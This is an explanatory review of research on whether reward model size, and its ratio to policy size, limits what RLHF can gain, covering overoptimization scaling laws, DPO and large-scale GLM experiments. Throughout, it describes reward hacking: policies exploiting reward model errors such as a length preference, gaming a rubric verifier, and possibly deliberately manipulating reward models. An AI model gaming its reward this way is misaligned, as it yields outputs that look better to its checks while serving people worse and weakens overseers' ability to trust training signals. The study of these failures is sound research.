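# Reward model size and policy size: does the reward model limit what RLHF can gain?

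## How can a reward model limit what RLHF achieves?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on people's preferences between its responses. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply. People cannot read every response the policy produces during training, so a second model, the reward model, scores the responses instead. It learns from a limited set of human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and its scores guide the policy's training.

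After some amount of RLHF, the policy stops improving by any measure except the reward model's score, and sometimes it gets worse. One suspected cause is that the reward model is too small, either in absolute terms or relative to the policy. The size ratio measures relative size and is the reward model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the network) divided by the policy's. For example, a 7-billion-parameter reward model used to train a 70-billion-parameter policy gives a size ratio of 0.1.

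### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps, starting with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained language model has only learned to continue text, so developers train it further on prompts with good responses until it answers questions in an acceptable form. OpenAI had contractors write these responses for InstructGPT, an early assistant model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

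Next, people compare several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model that learns from these pairs is a language model with one change. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. Reward models therefore come in the same range of sizes as other language models, and developers have to choose which size to use.

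The usual training rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores. For a prompt x, a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, with r for the score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over all pairs, where y₁ is the response that people chose. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, a score of 3 means nothing by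 itself. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset, so it doesn't directly constrain the scores of responses unlike any in those pairs.

In the last step the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. No person reads these responses during training. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, write the objective in its standard form:

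maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy during training, π₀ is the policy after supervised fine-tuning, and the average E runs over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The second term contains the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far training has moved the policy from its start:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)], with y drawn from π

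The distance is calculated by taking responses that the current policy writes, dividing each one's current probability by its probability at the start, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero before training. At 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a typical response is about 400 times as probable as it was at the start. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for this distance. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

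The literature mostly uses two algorithms for this. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) computes an "advantage", which is how much better the policy's output did than expected, and adjusts the output's probability accordingly. An additional model, the critic, provides the expectation. PPO also uses a clip that removes the incentive for any single update to move the policy far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Because of that division, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same advantages as scores of 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 and 2.04, so when a reward model can barely tell four responses apart, the tiny differences in its scores affect the policy as much as large ones would.

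A reward model can also improve responses without training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the KL distance from the original policy as log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n helps assess the reward model separately from the training algorithm. If a reward model picks good responses in best-of-n but training with it produces a mediocre policy, its choice of responses is probably not the limiting factor.

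### Plateau and overoptimization

An experimenter needs two scores to see whether training helps. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model that the policy trains against. The gold reward is the score from a separate, usually larger, model that stands in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues used a gold model to label all the comparisons their proxy models learned from, which made it easy to track both scores throughout a run.

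Gold reward is also an imperfect measure of what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, such as when a labeler picks a response that only looks right. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained their gold model on pairs of stories ordered by Reddit votes. They caution that agreement with those votes does not show that the model's preferences are reliable on stories that a policy writes later.

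Gains can end in two ways, and the table shows both with invented numbers. Runs A and B have the same proxy reward throughout.

| KL distance (nats) | Proxy reward, both runs | Gold reward, run A | Gold reward, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Run A plateaus at 16 nats, where quality stops rising while the proxy reward still rises. Run B peaks at the same point, with a gold reward of 0.9, and then overoptimizes, meaning that gold reward falls as proxy reward climbs. A developer who watched only the proxy could not tell the runs apart or see that either had gone wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both with one schematic curve, in which true preference "eventually saturates or decreases". Gao and colleagues fitted a law to curves like run B, while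 Hou and colleagues, with more than 200,000 prompts, describe something closer to run A. The distinction matters here because a plateau wastes computation while overoptimization damages the policy, and the two may have different causes.

### The capacity hypothesis

The hypothesis is that, with the same preference data, starting policy and training algorithm, a reward model with fewer parameters makes larger systematic errors on the responses the policy writes as training proceeds. These errors would make the gold reward level off or start to fall at a lower value than it would under a larger reward model.

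A reward model's errors limit RLHF mainly because they are systematic. Random errors would average out over many prompts, but a reward model is fixed during policy training, so it makes the same mistake each time it scores the same kind of response. Training on more prompts and for more steps then reinforces that mistake in the policy.

The mathematics of the objective shows what form the damage takes. Lambert derives the policy that would maximize reward minus KL penalty exactly. For two responses to the same prompt, its odds are

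π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x) = [π₀(y₁|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

Suppose y₁ contains a correct argument and y₂ a subtly broken one, and a small reward model misses the difference and scores them equally. The exponential is then 1, and the odds stay where supervised fine-tuning left them. No amount of training toward this optimum makes the correct argument more likely. Now suppose instead that y₂ is simply longer and the reward model gives length half a point. With β = 0.1 the odds in favor of the longer response grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. A missed distinction holds gold reward still, as in run A, and a false distinction can pull it down, as in run B. (Real training never reaches this optimum, and GRPO's rescaling can turn near-ties into noise, so the correspondence is loose.)

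Length is the standard example of a false distinction. Gao and colleagues imagine training comparisons in which the longer answer is always better. A reward model can fit those comparisons by scoring length. The policy then learns to write longer answers, eventually exceeding the lengths in the comparisons and reaching a point where extra words still raise the reward but no longer improve the answer. A larger reward model might have learned what made the longer answers better, perhaps their information content, but the loss doesn't require it to.

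Ordinary noise would not do this. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy score equals the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. For each extra point of proxy reward, the expected gold reward then rises by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The real fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise slows the gain but cannot reverse it. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

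### Why the size ratio might matter

The reasoning so far doesn't depend on the policy's size. A reward model could be too small for any policy, in which case only its absolute size would matter. The argument for the ratio of reward model size to policy size is that a stronger policy's outputs are harder to judge. When a weak policy attempts a proof twice, one attempt may address the question while the other drifts off topic, and a small reward model can recognize that difference. A strong policy may produce two fluent, well-organized attempts that differ only in that one divides by a quantity that can be zero.

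The noise formula illustrates this if X is the quality of one policy's responses to one prompt. In an invented example, a weak policy's responses vary in quality with variance 1, a strong policy's with variance 0.05, and a small reward model adds noise with variance 0.25 to both. Then 80% of each apparent gain is real for the weak policy, but only 17% for the strong one. Under the same assumptions, best-of-16 would raise the weak policy's quality by 1.58 and the strong policy's by 0.16. A larger reward model with noise variance 0.01 would increase these gains to 1.76 and 0.36, a much larger proportional improvement for the strong policy. But even a flawless reward model could raise the strong policy's quality by only 0.39, because its responses differ so little in quality. A small gain for a strong policy can therefore come from a weak reward model, a lack of room to improve, or both, and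 the cause can't be determined from the gain alone.

The ratio of reward model size to policy size may not matter in itself, because judging is often easier than writing. Many people can spot a flaw in a proof they could never have written. If the same holds for language models, nothing special happens when the policy becomes larger than the reward model. But the policy samples a great many responses, and training reinforces the ones that score well, so even the reward model's rare misjudgements turn up and get reinforced. This seems hard to settle without experiments.

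*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) names two accounts of what determines how fast and how far a policy exploits its reward model's errors. Wang's reward models are "judges", ordinary language models that read a math problem and a proposed solution and are asked whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends on how strongly the judge favors "Yes" over "No" as its next word. The determining factor is the difference in capability between judge and policy in the "gap account", and the judge's own ability in the "judge account". Most experiments cannot separate the two, because enlarging the reward model against a fixed policy changes both its absolute size and its size relative to the policy. Wang uses a crossed design, which compares different judges at similar gaps. In terms of size, one could keep the ratio at 2 by pairing a 2-billion-parameter reward model with a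 1-billion policy, and a 20-billion reward model with a 10-billion policy. If only the ratio mattered, the two policies should begin exploiting their reward models' errors at about the same point. However, parameter count is a rough proxy for capability, and two models of the same size can differ considerably as judges.

### Rival explanations

Four other causes could end the gains with a reward model of perfectly adequate size.

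The policy may have little headroom, or room to improve on the task, when RLHF begins. Gao and colleagues expect larger policies, which start out better, to gain less from the same reward model. Replacing the learned reward model with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the final answer or running tests, can help test for this because the policy's headroom stays the same.

The labels may be at fault instead. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, and no reward model can learn a clean ranking from comparisons on which people disagree so often. A few thousand pairs may also be too few to show what people value. Hou and colleagues suspect that a larger reward model tends to overfit the noise in human preferences, so extra parameters could even hurt. The experiments of Gao and colleagues provide little evidence about noisy labels, because their gold model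 always marked the response it scored higher as the preferred one.

A third possibility is a poor fit between the two models. The reward model has to score whatever the current policy writes, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from policies already trained by PPO. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, call the missing property "seamlessness". They measure it by weighting the size of each of the reward model's misjudgements by the probability that the policy writes that response. The harm therefore depends on how often the policy writes the misjudged responses, as well as on how many errors the reward model makes. This is why Raychev and colleagues separate accuracy on a fixed set of pairs from usefulness as a training reward.

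Finally, the optimizer may fail to improve the policy as much as the reward model allows. It may sample too few responses per prompt or take steps that are too large or too small. A strong KL penalty can also keep the policy too close to its starting point to reach better responses. Hou and colleagues list the optimization method, along with reward model errors, as a possible reason for the limits they report.

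Each explanation makes a different prediction about what happens when an experimenter enlarges the reward model and changes nothing else.

| What ends the gains | Effect of enlarging only the reward model | What should help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model too small | Gold reward reaches a higher peak or plateau | (enlarging is the remedy) |
| Little headroom | Gold reward hardly moves, in training or in best-of-n | Harder tasks, or a policy with more to learn |
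| Noisy or scarce labels | Little benefit, possibly a loss | Cleaner or more numerous comparisons |
| Poor fit | Better accuracy on held-out pairs, but not on the policy's own responses | Fresh comparisons between the current policy's responses |
| Optimizer | Best-of-n improves, the trained policy much less | A different algorithm or settings, with the same reward model |

The rows separate these explanations more cleanly than any real experiment can. "Enlarging only the reward model" usually means swapping in a larger pretrained model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, lists the characteristics of that pretrained model, along with the amount and noisiness of the data, among the factors that determine how well a reward model generalizes to new outputs. Poor fit is also hard to distinguish from lack of capacity, since a larger model may judge unfamiliar responses better. Poor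 fit is a separate explanation only if the misjudgements persist as the reward model grows, as Lu and colleagues claim they do.

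## How do the two sizes move the peak of RLHF?

Gao and colleagues ran the first careful test of the capacity hypothesis in 2022. They trained reward models of many sizes on the same comparisons, optimized the same policy against each one, and recorded where gold reward peaked. In a smaller side experiment, they kept the reward model fixed and enlarged the policy. Enlarging the reward model clearly moved the peak, but enlarging the policy hardly did, which is some evidence against the view that the ratio of the two sizes is what matters.

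### The 2022 experiment

The gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses. Gao and colleagues trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and tested them on the other 10,000. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, so the ratio of proxy size to policy size ran from 0.0025 to 2.5. Gao and colleagues also trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because they judged pairs hardly better than chance.

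The team then optimized the policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO. PPO ran without a KL penalty, so the policy could drift freely from its starting point. After the runs, the team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average gold score.

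The gold reward for a single prompt can jump up and down as optimization increases, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. In an example from the paper's appendix, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored the policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55.

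### Two laws for gold reward

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas on these averages and settled on one for each method. Both use d, the square root of the KL distance, with R for gold reward and natural logarithms throughout:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the curves. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective, which the literature also calls β.) Early on, α dominates and gold reward climbs. As d grows, the β term reduces the gain from each further unit of distance, until gold reward falls. The β term grows in proportion to d in best-of-n but only with the logarithm of d in RL, and RL reaches a far larger KL distance before it peaks. A KL distance of 10 therefore means something quite different for the two methods. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward makes the methods look much more alike,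 although RL reached the higher peak.

The team chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new data followed the predicted curve, so the law passed a fairly demanding test. For RL, they fitted the law to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen such data when they chose the formula. The RL law also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. Alternatives without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

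Why should gold reward rise with the square root of KL at all? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling that has this shape. In their model the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the starting policy picks among the responses without regard to reward. For a policy at KL distance K from the start, and for any positive number t, they show that

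gain in gold reward ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it becomes

gain ≤ σ√(2K) = √2 · σ · d

Even with a perfect reward model, the gain could not exceed this straight line in d. With an imperfect one, the gain starts as some fraction of that limit and then falls further below it. The limit is also proportional to σ, which matters when the policy grows.

The constants in the laws, α and β, depend on reward model size. In best-of-n, both changed smoothly as the reward model grew. In RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model, and only β changed, falling by roughly the same amount each time the reward model's size was multiplied by a given factor. They attribute most of β to the reward model's failures on responses unlike those it trained on. If they are right, larger reward models are more robust than small ones once the policy has moved far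 from its starting point. Ordinary noise in the scores should instead affect how far α falls below the slope of the proxy reward.

### Where the peaks lie

The peak follows from setting the slope of each law to zero. For RL the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d\* = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting this back into the law gives the height of the peak:

R\* = d\*(α − β(α/β − 1)) = βd\*

For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

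d\* = α/(2β) and R\* = α²/(4β)

(One caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score. By the law itself, that expression is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

In RL, β sits inside an exponential, so a small change in β can move the peak a lot. Suppose α = 0.6 and β is 0.20 for a small reward model and 0.18 for a larger one (illustrative values, not from the paper).

| | Smaller reward model, β = 0.20 | Larger reward model, β = 0.18 |
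|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 7.39 | 10.31 |
| KL distance at the peak (nats) | 55 | 106 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.48 | 1.86 |
| Gold reward at KL 55 | 1.48 | 1.77 |
| Gold reward at KL 106 | 1.37 | 1.86 |
| Training steps to the peak | 1,000 (assumed) | about 1,400 |

A 10% cut in β nearly doubles the KL distance at the peak and raises the peak's height by about a quarter. In best-of-n with α unchanged, the same cut would raise both d\* and R\* by only 11%.

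The last row assumes that the policy moves away from its start at the same rate under both reward models. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. The ratio of the two peaks in steps then equals the ratio of their distances, 10.31/7.39, or about 1.4. The KL at the peak doubles, but the policy needs only about 40% more training to reach it. This ratio would not hold if the two runs used different learning rates or batch sizes, or if one reward model pushed the policy harder.

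Most of the benefit in this example doesn't require longer training. At KL 55, where the smaller reward model has done all it can, the larger one is already ahead by 0.29, and the remaining steps add only another 0.08. A developer who swaps in a larger reward model and leaves the number of steps alone would get over three quarters of the improvement. The reason is that RL curves under this law are flat near the top. With u for the distance as a fraction of d\*, the law reduces to

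R / R\* = u(1 − log u)

This gives 85% of the peak gain at half the peak's distance, 61% at twice that distance, and zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses little of the gain, and much less than overshooting by a factor of two.

In these experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the peak gold reward. At a given KL distance, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, which only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend strongly on the training settings.

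The laws are less trustworthy outside the range of sizes behind them. If each tenfold increase in reward model size took another 0.02 off β in the example, the successive peaks would be 1.48, 1.86, 2.50 and 3.74, each step larger than the one before. With enough steps β would reach zero and the peak would disappear altogether. Nothing in the experiment supports returns that accelerate like this without end. What it does support is a steady improvement across a thousandfold range of sizes, with the policy and the amount of data held constant. (More comparisons also raised gold reward at a fixed size, so parameters are not the only way to a better reward model.)

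### A larger policy against the same reward model

That sweep changed both the reward model's absolute size and the ratio of its size to the policy's. Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, using the same reward model for both. They did this once with a 12-million-parameter reward model and once with a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy lowered the size ratio from 0.01 to 0.002 with the smaller reward model and from 2.5 to 0.5 with the larger one.

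The 6-billion-parameter policy started with higher gold reward and gained less before its peak, most visibly in best-of-n. But the two policies peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which shows how far the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors, was also almost the same. The results with the 3-billion-parameter reward model were similar.

This is evidence that the ratio of the two sizes isn't all that matters. If it were, making the policy five times larger would have the same effect as making the reward model five times smaller. The 12-million-parameter reward model would then be equivalent to one with 2.4 million parameters, in the range where reward models did hardly better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy should have learned almost nothing from it.

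The pairing with the 3-billion reward model is a less extreme comparison. If the reward models with β = 0.18 and β = 0.20 in the invented example differ in size by a factor of ten, and β changes linearly with the logarithm of size, a fivefold reduction from the larger one would move the peak from KL 106 to about 66. That shift would be easy to notice. Gao and colleagues had expected an earlier peak, and they describe the result as contrary to intuition.

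Results from two policies can't rule out a milder version of the account, in which the reward model's own size mostly determines the peak and the ratio of the two sizes shifts it slightly.

The larger policy's smaller gain looks more like a result of having less room to improve. If the RL law holds for both policies, an unchanged d\* requires an unchanged ratio α/β, so a lower peak requires α and β to shrink by the same proportion. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, for example, the peak stays at KL 55 but its height falls from 1.48 to 1.11. A smaller σ in the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derive has a similar effect, because it lowers the attainable gain by the same proportion at every distance. A larger policy that already writes mostly good responses would have a smaller σ. This is an inference, since Gao and colleagues don't report how much the responses of each policy varied in quality.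 But it fits the finding that a reward model 250 times larger left the pattern about the same. If the small reward model had been too weak to tell the stronger policy's responses apart, the 3-billion-parameter one should have closed some of the difference in gains.

KL might be a misleading scale here, if a nat of movement means less for a large model than for a small one. But counting steps doesn't support the ratio account either. The 6-billion-parameter policy had moved a shorter KL distance after the same number of steps, so it must have reached its peak after more steps. Gao and colleagues suggest a possible reason why larger policies don't exploit the reward model faster. If RLHF is viewed as updating a prior, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence, then a larger starting policy would model the human demonstrations it learned from better, without putting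 more pressure on the reward model.

The evidence is thin, though, because the team tried only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart. They say there may be trends that two sizes can't reveal, and Leo Gao calls the finding "very preliminary" in his summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum. The policies were also weak by present standards. Gao and colleagues didn't think they could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the laws may break down for policies that can.

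More recent work supports the finding in one setting and complicates it in another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that all learned to answer medical questions from the same weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. The verifier checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and a separate reference panel serves as the gold model. All three policies ended with about the same training reward, but the panel scored the larger ones higher. As training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the verifier newly marked as met, and this share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. So making the policy more than four times larger again did not noticeably speed up exploitation.

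By contrast, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when the reward model was a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning before picking the better of two stories. An 8-billion policy peaked near step 130 and a 4-billion policy near step 320, while policies of 1.7 and 0.6 billion were still close to their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. This is what we would expect if the peak depended on the size ratio. However, when the same judge gave only a verdict, the 8-billion policy didn't peak until step 450. The judge was half the policy's size both times, so the size ratio alone cannot explain the early peak.

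It's also unclear whether the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at a shorter KL distance or covered the same distance in fewer steps. The surviving KL records are too poorly documented in how they were processed to settle this, and Raychev and colleagues decline to base a quantitative law on them.

### When the policy is its own reward model

Another way to separate size from ratio is to fix the ratio and change the size. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by construction, because it trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus KL penalty. With λ for the penalty coefficient, to keep it apart from the β of the laws, one can rearrange that formula to express the difference in reward between two responses:

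r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = λ[log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]

The right-hand side contains only the policy π and its starting point π₀. DPO substitutes this expression into the usual loss for training a reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons. A response's implicit reward is then λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀. The policy and the reward model are the same network, so the size ratio is always one.

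Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters in this way. They trained each model for one pass through 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants that differ in the shape of the loss, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven penalty coefficients for each. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a trained model's summary to the one in the dataset.

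Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew. With loose penalties, they often peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. At the same penalty strength, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its starting point than the larger models, reached lower win rates, and began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none under IPO.

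Overoptimization came later as these three models grew, even though the size ratio stayed at one. In the policy comparison by Gao and colleagues, the ratio changed while the reward model stayed the same, and the peak hardly moved. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the size ratio alone does not determine when overoptimization begins.

This result is weaker evidence that reward model capacity is the cause, because in DPO the policy grows too. A larger Pythia model writes better to begin with and controls its drift better under the same penalty. There is some direct evidence that the implicit reward itself improves with size. Rafailov and colleagues found that response length explained much more of the variation in the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. The small model had relied on length, the shortcut Gao and colleagues used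 to illustrate how a proxy goes wrong.

The RL law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates surprisingly well, given that it came from PPO runs. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But the best-of-n law, which is a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the square root of KL as the right scale but don't show which law is right. Any prediction of the peak depends on which law is used, because β has an exponential effect on the peak in the RL law and a proportional effect in the best-of-n law.

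Overoptimization in DPO may also not be the same phenomenon. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this form of DPO doesn't sample new responses from the policy during training, so there are none for a reward model to score incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues point to a gap in the loss, which depends only on responses that appear in the comparisons. They give an example with three possible responses, where one comparison favors the first over the second and another favors the second over the first. If the starting policy gives these two equal probability, every policy that keeps their probabilities equal achieves the same minimal loss. One such policy gives each of them 50%. Another gives each almost nothing and puts nearly all its probability on the third response, which appears in neither comparison. Training can move the policy from one to the other without changing the loss.

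### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

The most precise numbers in this area rest on a gold model that stands in for people, and this could distort the effect of reward model size in particular. In the 2022 experiment, the proxies and the gold model all had the GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real preferences. A 3-billion-parameter proxy may match a 6-billion-parameter gold model better than a 3-million-parameter one does for reasons that have little to do with how well it predicts what people want. Some of the fall in β could reflect this growing resemblance, and the benefit of size with human labels would then be smaller than the scaling laws imply.

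The gold model and the proxy can also share mistakes. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, the policy learns to sound confident, and proxy and gold reward rise together. People reading the responses might have noticed a decline long before the measured peak. The gold model was trained on a limited set of human comparisons, so its scores presumably become less reliable as the policy moves away from the kind of text in those comparisons. At high KL distances, where the measured curves turn down, gold reward could fall because the responses get worse or because the gold model scores good responses too low.

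The setup also leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people actually want, which leogao thinks plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal for an AI system. A reward model with unlimited parameters would still learn to reproduce the labels, including their mistakes.

A larger gold model makes resemblance between the gold model and the proxy less of a concern, but the other concerns remain. Aouad and colleagues repeated the synthetic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from a different model family. They did not train a policy. Instead, they used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimum of RL with a KL penalty. They leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

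## What was found at 9 to 200 billion parameters?

The 2022 experiment used policies of at most 6 billion parameters and a gold model in place of human raters. In December 2024, Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI published benchmark results for policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters. A larger reward model raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's scores on reasoning tasks by one or two percentage points. Benchmark scores leveled off early in training while the proxy reward kept rising, and larger policies gained less from RLHF than smaller ones. A reward model that is too small could produce all three results, but only the first comes from an experiment that varied reward model size.

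### How the study worked

All the models came from the GLM family. The team fine-tuned the open GLM4-9B model and, in most runs, used the result as the starting policy. They also trained policies and reward models of about 32 and 200 billion parameters. About 40% of the data was general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% programming.

The reward model learned from two kinds of label. For chat it learned from comparisons, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For mathematics and programming, each response had a label c, equal to 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and the model learned to estimate the probability p of a correct response by minimizing

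−[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the response is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong. Most of the study's main results concern reasoning tasks, so they are mostly evidence about how a policy learns from a reward model trained to predict correctness, and only indirect evidence about preferences over tone or clarity.

During training, the policy generated several responses to each prompt, and the team rescaled the scores within each prompt's group of responses, under both PPO and GRPO. The batch size grew in proportion to the number of responses, so a run with 16 responses per prompt made as many updates as a run with 4 but used four times as many responses per update. In the tests, the trained policy answered each question once, choosing the most probable word at every step.

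### A 32-billion reward model against a 9-billion one

Hou and colleagues trained reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data, with minimal differences in settings. They used each to train the 9-billion-parameter policy, so the reward models were 1 and about 3.6 times the policy's size. Before RLHF, the policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. Four test reasoning: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The fifth, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

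| Responses per prompt | Algorithm | Average with 9B reward model | Average with 32B reward model | Advantage of 32B | Advantage on the four reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PPO | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | GRPO | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 16 | PPO | 53.0 | 53.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 16 | GRPO | 53.1 | 53.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With PPO, the larger reward model's advantage fell from 1.2 points (53.5 vs. 52.3) at four responses per prompt to 0.6 points (53.6 vs. 53.0) at sixteen, because the extra responses added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and only 0.1 with the larger one. GRPO shows the same pattern. Including MMLU makes the drop look larger than it is on the reasoning tasks alone, where the advantage under PPO fell by about a third, from 1.6 to 1.1 points.

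The evidence that a larger reward model helps is fairly strong. The 32-billion-parameter reward model did better in all 16 comparisons, which covered four reasoning tasks, two numbers of responses and two algorithms, though these comparisons aren't independent because they all involve the same two reward models. In both *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter policy also did best with the largest of several reward models, which had 72 billion parameters.

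The evidence that the advantage shrinks is weaker, because it rests on changes of about half a point between single scores without error margins. On a benchmark of 500 questions, half a point is two or three questions. The advantage also doesn't shrink steadily from the start, since Hou and colleagues saw it consistently only with more than two responses per prompt.

If the shrinking is real, it could have two causes. Some of the smaller reward model's errors may be particular to individual responses, so that they partly cancel when each update draws on 16 responses instead of 4. That would leave only its errors on whole classes of responses, which are the ones that matter for the capacity hypothesis. Alternatively, something other than the reward model may set a ceiling near 54, which the larger reward model reaches with few responses and the smaller one approaches with many. In that case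 a larger reward model would make training more efficient without raising its limit. Runs with 64 or 256 responses per prompt would help to decide, because the gap should settle above zero under the first explanation and close under the second.

The 32-billion-parameter reward model with 4 responses per prompt did better than the 9-billion-parameter one with 16. Hou and colleagues recommend enlarging the reward model and sampling 4 or 8 responses per prompt, and describe both as cost-effective.

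### Chat and general knowledge

The order reversed on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of how well models meet users' needs. The team left out its mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions to focus on general preferences, and the policy trained with the 9-billion-parameter reward model had a clear advantage on the remaining questions. This reversal deserves more weight than a single exception usually would, because AlignBench is the closest of the study's benchmarks to what developers want RLHF for.

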